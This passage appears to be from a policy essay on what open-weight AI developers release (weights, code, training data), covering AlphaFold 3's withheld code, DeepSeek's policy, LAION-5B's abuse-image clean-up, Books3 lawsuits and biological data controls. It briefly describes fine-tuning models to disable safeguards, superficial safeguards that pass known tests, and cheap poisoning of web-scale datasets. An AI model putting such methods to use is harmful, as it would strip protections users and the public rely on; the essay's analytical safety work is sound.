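Both sets of rules are only as good as the tests behind them. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight safety, several of which affect this procedure directly. Developers have no standard set of attacks to run against their own models, so results from different companies are hard to compare. They could also use superficial safeguards that withstand the few attacks in a known test but fail against others. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, that had undergone hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab's study of Inkling is another case, though the company doesn't place that model at the frontier.

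A more basic problem with filtering is that researchers can't yet predict which abilities a model will develop from a given collection of data. A model might work out something dangerous by combining documents that each look harmless, and even a perfect filter for hazardous documents wouldn't prevent that.

The original developer tests only its own version, but people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Testing all of them for further tampering would take a lot of computing power, and websites that host models struggle to find even the models that break the sites' own rules.

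### When developers judge their own models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab all want people to use their models, and each helps decide whether its own model is safe enough to publish. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves when these conflict with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's policy leaves room for that conflict. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. In the invented example, a model that scored 84 would be one point below the red line, and DeepSeek could decide in private whether that margin was enough. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams that include safety, law and product development. It can invite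 outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who test a model independent of those who manage its release, and to explain in the model's documentation why it decided to publish.

On 4 December, a day after the policy's publication, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed it from its website, though other people had saved copies. The removal makes it harder for users to hold DeepSeek to the policy, but it doesn't show that the company has abandoned it.

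Developers have some reasons to judge their own models. They know the model best, they can give testers full access to the weights, and no outside body has an agreed threshold for them to use instead. An outsider can still check the evidence. Concordia AI designed and ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Other developers could adopt this arrangement before publishing weights, but the tester should also see the developer's red line before the tests begin and report publicly whether the model crossed it.

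## Deciding on the code

Developers normally release inference code with the weights, but they can decide separately whether to release four other kinds of code. Training code adjusts the weights. Data-processing code filters and formats the examples. Evaluation code gives the model test questions and scores the answers. Infrastructure code makes large runs efficient, for instance by moving data quickly between thousands of chips.

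| Kind of code | What it adds for someone with the paper | What it adds for someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The exact architecture, but nothing to run | A working model |
| Training | Settings and small choices the paper leaves out | A way to train new versions as the developer did |
| Data processing | The exact rules for keeping or removing an example | A way to prepare new data in the same form |
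| Evaluation | A check on how the developer calculated its scores | A way to repeat the scores |
| Infrastructure | Cheaper training of any large model | Cheaper running and further training |

Training code lets researchers run experiments that weights alone don't allow. Outsiders could run AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2021 model for predicting protein shapes, but they had no code to train it until the OpenFold project wrote some. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes how the team then trained 15 copies from different random starting points to measure the effect of chance. The model could reach 90% of its final accuracy in under 3% of the training time. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, OpenFold also showed that a version trained only on one common protein structure, the alpha helix, could still roughly predict another, the beta sheet. Researchers couldn't have run that experiment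 on DeepMind's finished weights, because DeepMind had already trained the model on both structures.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. The paper came without code or weights. It included pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run on a computer. Scientists could use the model on a free website, but only for non-commercial work, and they were limited to a fixed list of small molecules and ten predictions a day. At that rate, a study of 10,000 combinations would take almost three years. DeepMind later raised the daily limit to 20.

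In the letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested to the journal's editors that the AlphaFold 3 paper had been published without its code. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group objected that the website didn't accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test a central claim that the model worked on them. They also expected that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

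*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that when code isn't openly available, the journal considers several factors, including biosecurity, and works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. Biosecurity is a weak explanation in this case. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk, though that judgement may have assumed that access would be through the restricted website. The company also had a commercial motive. A *Nature* news report, which Human Progress quotes, says the company thought the website balanced access for research against its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

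While the scientists were still collecting signatures, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the inference code for non-commercial use, but the release did not include the training code. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two to three days.

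### How close the copies came

At the time of the November release, the bioinformatics website CBIRT already listed versions by Baidu, ByteDance, Chai Discovery and Ligo Biosciences, though Ligo's had limited abilities. In the same month, a group led from MIT posted Boltz-1. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso et al., 2025) describes how the group started from the supplement to DeepMind's paper, changed several of the algorithms, and trained its model with about a quarter of the computing time. The group published the weights, training code, inference code, data and tests, and allowed commercial use.

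The Chai-1 and Boltz-1 teams reported that their copies were about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Part of the evidence was indirect, since the MIT Jameel Clinic said that Boltz-1 matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". On one set of structures, Boltz-1 predicted 83% of the contacts between proteins acceptably, compared with 76% for Chai-1. But *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* later tested all three on complexes from the immune system, such as an antibody attached to its target, and AlphaFold 3 was generally more accurate than both copies.

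The table also draws on *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) and Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*.

| Model | Date | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
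| Chai-1 | 2024 | Generally lower on immune complexes |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | On a par in its developers' tests; generally lower on immune complexes |
| Boltz-2 | 2025 | Slightly lower |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | Close, with some differences |
| Protenix-v1 (ByteDance) | February 2026 | Higher in its developers' tests, with the same training-data cutoff, model size and inference budget |
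| ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE | 2026 | Higher in Tamarind Bio's tests |

Tamarind Bio sells access to such models, so it has an interest in good results. It also says that many earlier models did worse in independent tests than their developers had claimed.

Withholding AlphaFold 3's code kept other companies from having a comparable model for about six months. It seems to have preserved a small lead in accuracy for longer, perhaps until 2026. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that some technical settings appear in neither the code nor the supplement, and that such details matter. A slightly better model could be worth a lot to a drug company. But the secrecy also helped create the competition. According to MIT CSAIL, AlphaFold 3's restrictions "kicked off a global race" to build a version that companies could use.

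For those six months, scientists couldn't properly check a prominent result, and several groups spent their time rebuilding the same model. Once scientists had the inference code, they could do research that the website didn't allow. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), for example, compares the model's predictions on three kinds of chip.

Much of the work that needed training code used the copies instead. *SimpleFold* (2025), another protein model, thanks the Boltz-1 team for its code, and NVIDIA's *Fold-CP* (2026) uses the Boltz models to show how to spread large predictions over many chips. Five drug companies agreed to train OpenFold3 on their own confidential structures, each using 4,000 to 8,000 pairs of proteins and drugs. If DeepMind had released its training code, these groups could have improved its model.

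### Code that makes every developer faster

AlphaFold 3's training code would have helped people build one kind of model. Infrastructure code can help with almost any large model. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published five sets of it, one a day. DeepSeek (2025) described them as "humble building blocks" of its online service. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists all five:

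- FlashMLA speeds up part of the calculation a model makes for each new token.
- DeepEP moves data between chips for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.
- DeepGEMM multiplies large tables of numbers stored at low precision.
- Optimized Parallelism Strategies divide the work among many chips.
- 3FS, a file system, gives the chips fast access to stored data.

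According to a thread about *DeepSeek-R1* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, FlashMLA reaches a top speed of 580 trillion operations a second on NVIDIA's H800 chip. One tool's top speed is of little use for estimating what another developer would save. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many developers used the five tools or how much money they saved.

The possible saving from faster code depends on how much of a training run the improved step takes up. If the step takes a share p of the time and the new code makes it s times as fast, the run takes 1 − p + p/s of its former time. For example, making a step that takes 30% of the time run 1.5 times as fast cuts the total time by 10%. That would have saved DeepSeek about $600,000 on the $6 million base model behind R1, and it would save a company $30 million on a $300 million training run.

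Infrastructure code contains no knowledge of pathogens or software flaws, and a criminal without a large cluster can't train a model with it. But any developer can use it, and might use the resources it saves to run more tests or train a bigger model, depending on how careful they are. If everyone builds models with dangerous abilities sooner, governments and software makers have less time to prepare. The six steps for estimating marginal risk can easily miss this harm because they start with one kind of misuse.

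A developer that worries mainly about criminals therefore has little reason to keep most infrastructure code private. FlashMLA is a partial exception because it makes a finished model cheaper to run, including for someone misusing it. A developer that worries about the pace of the whole field has more reason to keep code private, but it should first check whether its rivals already have equivalent code, since in that case secrecy mainly hurts universities.

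### Why evaluation code should come out early

A developer can choose its scoring rules after seeing which ones give its model higher scores. Publishing the evaluation code before the final tests makes this harder, and publishing it with the results lets others repeat the tests before the scores are widely accepted.

The code can also reveal mistakes that are hard to find in a paper. In 2026, a Hugging Face project had 1,221 people use AI coding agents to check papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports a case in which padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs equally long, had distorted an evaluation. In *RECLAIM*, a test of whether agents can reproduce research, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) also found that the released model description or settings file contradicted the paper in seven of 100 cases.

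The main objection to publishing a test is that developers can train on it, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. The best models now do so well on CORE-Bench, a public test of rerunning scientists' code, that it is nearly useless for comparing them. Their scores alone can't show how much of that performance comes from memorizing the test rather than from skill.

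This supports hiding the questions more than the code. A developer can publish the scoring program with a few sample questions and keep the rest private, or write new questions regularly. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their test so that others can rebuild it each year from new papers. The Boltz-1 team built its test from protein structures released after the model's training data cutoff. The test works for later models only if their developers respect the same cutoff, as ByteDance did with Protenix-v1.

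Releasing tests of dangerous skills requires more care. A program that automatically checks whether a model has broken into a system can also supply the rewards for training a model to break in. OpenAI used hacking exercises in this way when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. Developers should give such programs to government institutes and vetted testers, and publish the method and the scores.

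### Can AI agents rewrite withheld code?

The experts who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 needed months. If a coding agent can do such work from the paper alone, withholding code protects much less. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents limited computing time to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, all of which used public data.

| What the papers' authors had published | Share reproduced by the best agent |
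|---|---|
| Code and weights | 41% |
| Code but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The three groups contain different papers, so part of the gap may come from harder papers in the last group. The figures probably also understate what agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and gave each agent only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. An attempt cost about $12, so a rival could afford many attempts.

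The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, made their agent list every claim, record its evidence and pass a series of checks before it could finish. In 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 results it had listed without being allowed to use the papers' original code. However, it chose both the results and the standard for a match. Three of the papers date from 2016 and 2017, so the model behind the agent may have seen code for them in training.

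*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) isolates the effect of code better because it gave agents different amounts of information about the same social science study. Claude Code exactly reproduced at most 1% of the published figures without the original code, and OpenAI's Codex at most 40%, but both reproduced about 100% with it. Both agents could still reliably reach the study's main conclusions from its description of the methods alone.

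Someone checking a result may need the exact figures, while a rival usually needs only a method that works. Withholding code therefore hinders checking more than copying, and better AI agents will probably widen the difference. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), researchers checking results by hand reproduced six of seven papers with public code and data, but only five of 15 with public data alone.

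None of these tests asked an agent to rebuild something as large as AlphaFold 3, which would also take a lot of computing power. A developer that plans to withhold training code can test how much protection that would give. Before publication, it can give the draft paper to the strongest agents available, ask them to reproduce a small version of the main result, and see how far they get. If they succeed in a few days, keeping the code private will do little to stop rivals.

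## Deciding on the training data

Developers release training data less often than the paper, weights or code, mainly because most of it is other people's work. Publishing a collection of web pages, books and pictures means distributing copies of them, which a developer may have no right to do even where the law lets it train on them. Releasing the data could also let rivals copy the developer's choice of sources. And the developer can't be sure what it would be publishing, because nobody can read billions of documents before a release.

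### What researchers can learn only from the data

Releasing the training data lets researchers check whether a model was trained on the questions in a public test, because they can search the data for each question. If they have only the weights, they can prompt the model with half a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is good evidence that the question was in the training data, but a failure means little, because training on a question can raise a model's score without making the model able to reproduce it.

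Measuring memorisation also requires the training data. Researchers draw passages at random from the training text, give the model the beginning of each and compare its continuation with the original. If the model reproduces 20 of 2,000 passages word for word, it can recite about 1% of its training text in this way. People without the data can collect recited passages, but they can't estimate what share of the training text the model can recite or check whether it recites a passage because that passage appeared in the data many times.

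Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from Ai2 that compares a model's answer with the model's entire training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds. It works like this:

1. In advance, the tool's builders sort every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A program can find any phrase in such a list by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.
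2. From each point in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that also occurs in the data.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, which it identifies by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 1 in 10,000, while two that each make up 0.001% give 1 in 10 billion. For an answer of average length, it keeps about 23 passages.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their wording fits the question and answer.

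In one example, the model correctly answered a question from AIME 2024, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek used to test R1. The tool found one step of the solution, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. Many problems need this calculation, so evidence that the question had leaked would have to be a match for the question itself.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it trailed another method by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

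To measure how training data affects a model, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data. Magnusson and colleagues did this in *DataDecide* (2025), another Ai2 project, using 25 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, with three random starting points per size, for a total of 1,050 training runs. In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that gave the better model at 150 million weights also gave the better model at 1 billion. A university group can therefore learn a lot about data from small models, though the study doesn't establish that the ranking holds for models hundreds of times larger.

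### Personal information and tampering

Web crawlers collect personal details along with everything else. In 2024 Human Rights Watch sent LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training image models, 399 links to pictures that might reveal children's private information. LAION (2024) could confirm this for only some of the links but removed every match from its LAION-5B dataset. The dataset had already drawn criticism for containing pictures of patients, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

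Publishing a dataset adds to the privacy risk from personal details already on the public web, because people can search the dataset and keep their copy after the original page has gone. LAION reduced the second problem by publishing links and captions without the pictures, so a link stops working when someone deletes the picture. This protects privacy but makes research harder to reproduce, because two groups that download the pictures a year apart will train on different data.

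Links also make tampering easier. Anyone who gains control of a listed address can replace the picture there with one that teaches a model something false or harmful. Researchers call this poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier list, or about 40,000 pictures.

LAION responded in early 2023 by computing a hash for each picture in LAION-5B. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all, so people who download the pictures can reject any that someone has replaced. Keeping the list of pictures secret would have given less protection, because an attacker can still put poisoned material on popular websites and wait for crawlers to collect it. Secrecy would also have prevented outsiders from checking the data for poison.

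### How Stanford found illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B contained more than 5.8 billion links from Common Crawl, and developers trained the popular Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. LAION had tried to filter out illegal content, but 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* cites public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets included child sexual abuse images.

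In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began to look for them, after an outsider had reported suspicious content and failed to get anyone to act. The law doesn't allow researchers to search for such images by looking at them. Thiel explained the way round this in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team picked out links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit.
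2. It sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares it with known abuse images. The team never downloaded the pictures.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches.
4. The team used the confirmed matches to find pictures that LAION's data described in mathematically similar terms, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
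5. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked its top results.
6. The team compared the hashes in LAION's data with a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so the team had to choose which images to check.

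Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) The team had found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images were only about one link in six million, but anyone who had downloaded all the pictures now possessed illegal ones. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

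LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months.

### The clean-up, the copies and the models

Removing the links to abuse images was difficult because, if LAION had deleted only those links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old list with the new one. Thiel had run into this problem and doubted that trimming the list would be enough.

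LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. By comparing them with the hashes it had computed to guard against poisoning, it found 2,236 matches without opening any links. It then deleted about 65 million entries, including many that merely looked explicit and had suspicious captions, so someone who compares the two lists will find only about one known match in every 29,000 deleted links. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries. To download either version, people have to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

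LAION called 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only exact copies of images its partners already knew about. Hashes like these don't match cropped or resized copies, or abuse images that nobody has reported, though the wider deletion may have caught some of both.

LAION couldn't take back copies of the old dataset. It urged people to delete them, or to remove everything missing from the new list, but couldn't force them to. Cleaning the list also didn't change the models already trained on the old version. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from these models, and that people had probably made thousands of versions of one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway removed that model from Hugging Face only in late August 2024, days after a researcher had asked about it, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator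 training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a planned retirement of old code and models. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model still circulated widely.

Thiel's report was cautious about how much the illegal images had influenced the models. Image generators can combine what they learn from legal adult pictures and from ordinary pictures of children, so removing every illegal image from the training data would not have been enough to prevent the models from generating new ones. Thiel also faulted developers for training models on both.

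The case is an argument against both publishing unchecked data and keeping data secret. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public, and suspected that the data behind other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Developers can compare their data with child-safety organisations' hash lists before training, whether or not they publish it. According to Thiel, LAION could have filtered out all the known images that way.

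### Books3 and the legal reason for secrecy

Books3 is a collection of about 197,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser released in 2020. EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Meta named it as a source in its first Llama report in February 2023, and that July several authors cited the report in a lawsuit against the company. Later the same month, Meta's report on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but other developers could see that naming a source might help someone sue them.

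Authors sued Anthropic over its training data even though the company never published it. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. According to the ruling, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in 2021, and the company later took at least seven million copies from two other pirate libraries. Anthropic settled the claims over those two libraries for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

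Keeping training data secret doesn't protect a company if a court orders it to hand over its records. Secrecy can still prevent lawsuits, because authors who don't know a company used their books have little reason to sue. At $3,000 a book, 10,000 pirated books included in a dataset by mistake could cost $30 million, which would ruin many small developers.

The fear of lawsuits explains most developers' behaviour better than safety does. A developer worried only about misuse would hold back the small dangerous part of its data and publish the rest, or at least name the sources. Most open-weight developers do neither, yet they publish weights, which are far more useful to a criminal than web pages. Developers can have a legal reason to withhold even data they obtained lawfully, since a newspaper can license its archive for training without letting the developer pass it on. But the companies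 that relied most on pirated material benefit most from secrecy. Some developers publish their data despite the legal risk, including those of Apertus 1.5 and Olmicro.

### Graded access to biological data

Safety is a much better reason for secrecy in biology. Developers of some biological models leave out data on dangerous viruses, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. In October 2026, AISI reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* that this works selectively but may not last. In the underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data made protein models worse at tasks about viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. But someone with the missing data may be able to recover the ability by training the model further, as Black and colleagues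 partly did with Evo 2.

Filtering therefore works best if the missing data is hard to get. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu is one of the researchers behind a proposal for five levels of access. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*:

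| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species or escape detection | For users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | For approved uses, in a secure environment |
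| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | As level 3, with screening beforehand |

In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data, and only checked results come out. If they train a model on the most hazardous data, its weights stay inside. Secure environments already work for health records, although training large models in them would take far more computing power.

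The proposal applies only to new data, so it wouldn't stop anyone from training Evo 2 on viral genomes that are already public. It would matter more as laboratories produce better measurements of what particular mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling such data would make it safer to publish the weights of biological models. A developer could therefore restrict a small dataset and release the model openly.

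### Objections from people who need the data

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data in principle, but people who work with the data worry about the details. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an admirer of the proposal at the University of Virginia, raises one such concern. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks others were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4 of the proposed controls.

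Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions during a serious outbreak. But for COVID-19, a panel would have had to make that decision in January 2020, before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. It would be safer to lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities report a new human disease, and let the panel reimpose them later.

Delays in getting access to data also matter. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that American committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months, and that scientists find some of their decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body and public money for secure environments. American money might not help a laboratory in a poor country, though. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports a concern that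 badly designed safeguards would hurt researchers there most, because they rely on open software to fight disease.

Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed interviews with 20 experts from American institutions, 19 of them academic virologists. Almost none wanted a list of forbidden computer experiments, though a few thought some experiments made sense only with restricted access. The interviews are weak evidence of what virologists think about the five levels, because they took place in 2024, before the proposal, and most of the people invited never replied.

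The levels might also restrict the wrong data. Allison Berke, who co-wrote the proposal, told Scientific American (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*) that nobody knows whether a model would need specific flu data to recreate the 1918 pandemic virus or could work it out from viral genomes in general. If general data is enough, restricting levels 3 and 4 would burden researchers without stopping much misuse.

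Some restriction may still lead to more sharing. According to *Methods for safely sharing dual-use genetic data*, fear of misuse can make scientists reluctant to share pathogen data, and a trusted system would give them an alternative to withholding it. The case for control is strongest at level 4, where few people need the data and the possible harm is greatest. It is weakest at level 1, because health agencies need viral genomes to track new variants. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* describes how an interruption in one viral data service badly weakened COVID-19 monitoring.

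### Releasing the data in part

A developer that can't publish all its data has several other options, and each leaves some research possible.

| What the developer offers | A question researchers can answer | A question they can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | How much of the text was in Swahili? | Was this test question in it? |
| List of sources | Did the developer use this newspaper? | Which articles survived the filters? |
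| Search tool | How often did this sentence appear? | Would the model be worse without it? |
| Processing recipe | Does this filter improve a model trained on other data? | What did this model learn from? |
| Cleaned subset | Which of two filters works better on this data? | Was a missing document in the original? |
| Access for approved researchers | How much of its data has the model memorised? | Can a critic without approval repeat the result? |

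A summary of the training data is the least useful option for science, although the law requires some developers to publish one. A list of sources takes little more work to prepare and lets researchers look for obvious gaps or biases. The processing recipe is most valuable when published with the list, because other people can then build a similar dataset, if not the same one.

A developer that can't publish its training data could offer a search tool that lets outsiders check the data for test questions. Ai2 runs such a tool, OLMoTrace, on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of storage, which any large developer could afford. OLMoTrace shows users the text around each match, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could expose personal or copyrighted material. A developer could instead show only the number of matches and limit how many searches each person makes. Writers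 could still search for sentences from their own books, so a company that fears copyright claims will be almost as reluctant to offer a search tool as to publish the data. An outside auditor should confirm that the tool covers all the data.

A developer that releases a cleaned subset of its training data has to say what it removed and how much. Suppose it publishes 90% of its documents and a researcher doesn't find a test question in them. If the developer chose the missing 10% at random, a question that occurred only once in the full data would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the missing part. If it removed copyrighted textbooks instead, the chance could be much higher.

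Giving approved researchers access to the data preserves the most opportunities for research, including experiments that train new models on the real data, if the secure environment has enough computing power. This works badly if the developer chooses the researchers, because the developer can turn away those most likely to find something embarrassing. An independent body could choose them instead, with deadlines and appeals like those that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

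A developer should choose among these options before it collects the data. It can't easily publish a list of sources if nobody recorded them, or a subset if it no longer knows each document's licence. LAION could clean its dataset without opening the links only because it had computed the hashes a year earlier for another purpose.

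## Checking what the released parts add up to

A developer that decides on the paper, weights, code and data separately can make four sensible decisions and still give away something it meant to keep. If it withholds only the weights, anyone who can pay for the training run can use the published code, data and settings to build much the same model. Published parts can also undo a safeguard. If a developer filters hazardous documents out of its training data, publishes the weights, and then publishes a list of the removed documents so that others can study the filter, anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has the model and a list of documents to retrain it on.

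After deciding on each part, a developer should estimate what it would cost someone else to rebuild the parts it withheld. The estimate must account for everything public, including what other developers have released.

### What a copy costs

A simple account of the cost has four terms:

cost of a copy = final training runs + failed experiments + data work + engineering

"Failed experiments" is shorthand for all the trial runs before the final ones, including successful runs that only helped choose a setting. Data work means collecting, cleaning and generating examples, and engineering means the staff time needed to make everything run.

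Readers of a detailed paper learn which settings worked, so they can skip many of the failed experiments. Training code saves them most of the engineering and, if it includes the exact settings, most of the remaining experiments. The training data saves them the data work. Only the weights save them the cost of the final training runs, and someone who just wants to use the model can then skip the experiments, engineering and data work too.

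Few developers publish enough to put numbers on these terms. Ai2 did so for Olmo 3, a fully open family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 1.49 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips for the final runs and 6.85 million for the trial runs. Generating training data took another 4.87 million hours on AMD chips. Converting these hours into a total cost takes some assumptions:

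- An H100 costs $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used for their own estimate.
- An hour on an AMD chip costs a third as much, because it draws about a third of the power. This is a rough guess, and Morrison and colleagues warn that hours on the two chips aren't directly comparable.
- Each of the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3 worked on it for a year at a cost of $300,000, and a third of that time went on data. (The time and the salaries are invented.)

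| Term | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million hours × $2 | $3.0 million |
| Failed experiments | 6.85 million hours × $2 | $13.7 million |
| Data work | 4.87 million hours × $2 ÷ 3, plus $3 million in salaries | $6.2 million |
| Engineering | $6 million in salaries | $6.0 million |
| Total | | $28.9 million |

Suppose also that the paper saves someone copying the model half of the failed experiments, the training code saves them the other half and all but $1 million of the engineering cost, and the training data saves them all the data work.

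| What is public | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $28.9 million |
| Paper | $22.1 million |
| Paper and training data | $15.8 million |
| Paper and training code | $10.2 million |
| Paper, training code and training data | $4.0 million |

Publishing the data saves a copier $6.2 million whether or not the training code is public. That is 28% of the remaining cost if only the paper is public, and 61% if the training code is public too. A developer that considered the data separately from the other parts would miss this difference. The cost in the last row is about a seventh of the cost in the first, so withholding only the weights would give little protection against a company that could afford to start from nothing.

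The split between the parts is a guess, but the largest term is based on reliable measurements. Trial runs took 82% of the H100 hours. Their share was highest in mid-training, a later stage on a small, carefully chosen mix of data, where they took 97.5%, or 39 hours for every hour of final training. A short table of data proportions in a paper can therefore save a rival a lot of money. Trial runs seem to dominate for much larger models too, since Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for only 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

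Copying only one of the models would cost less. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips. A copier with the same equipment would also need at least about eight weeks, however much the developer publishes.

### How outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 and CLIP

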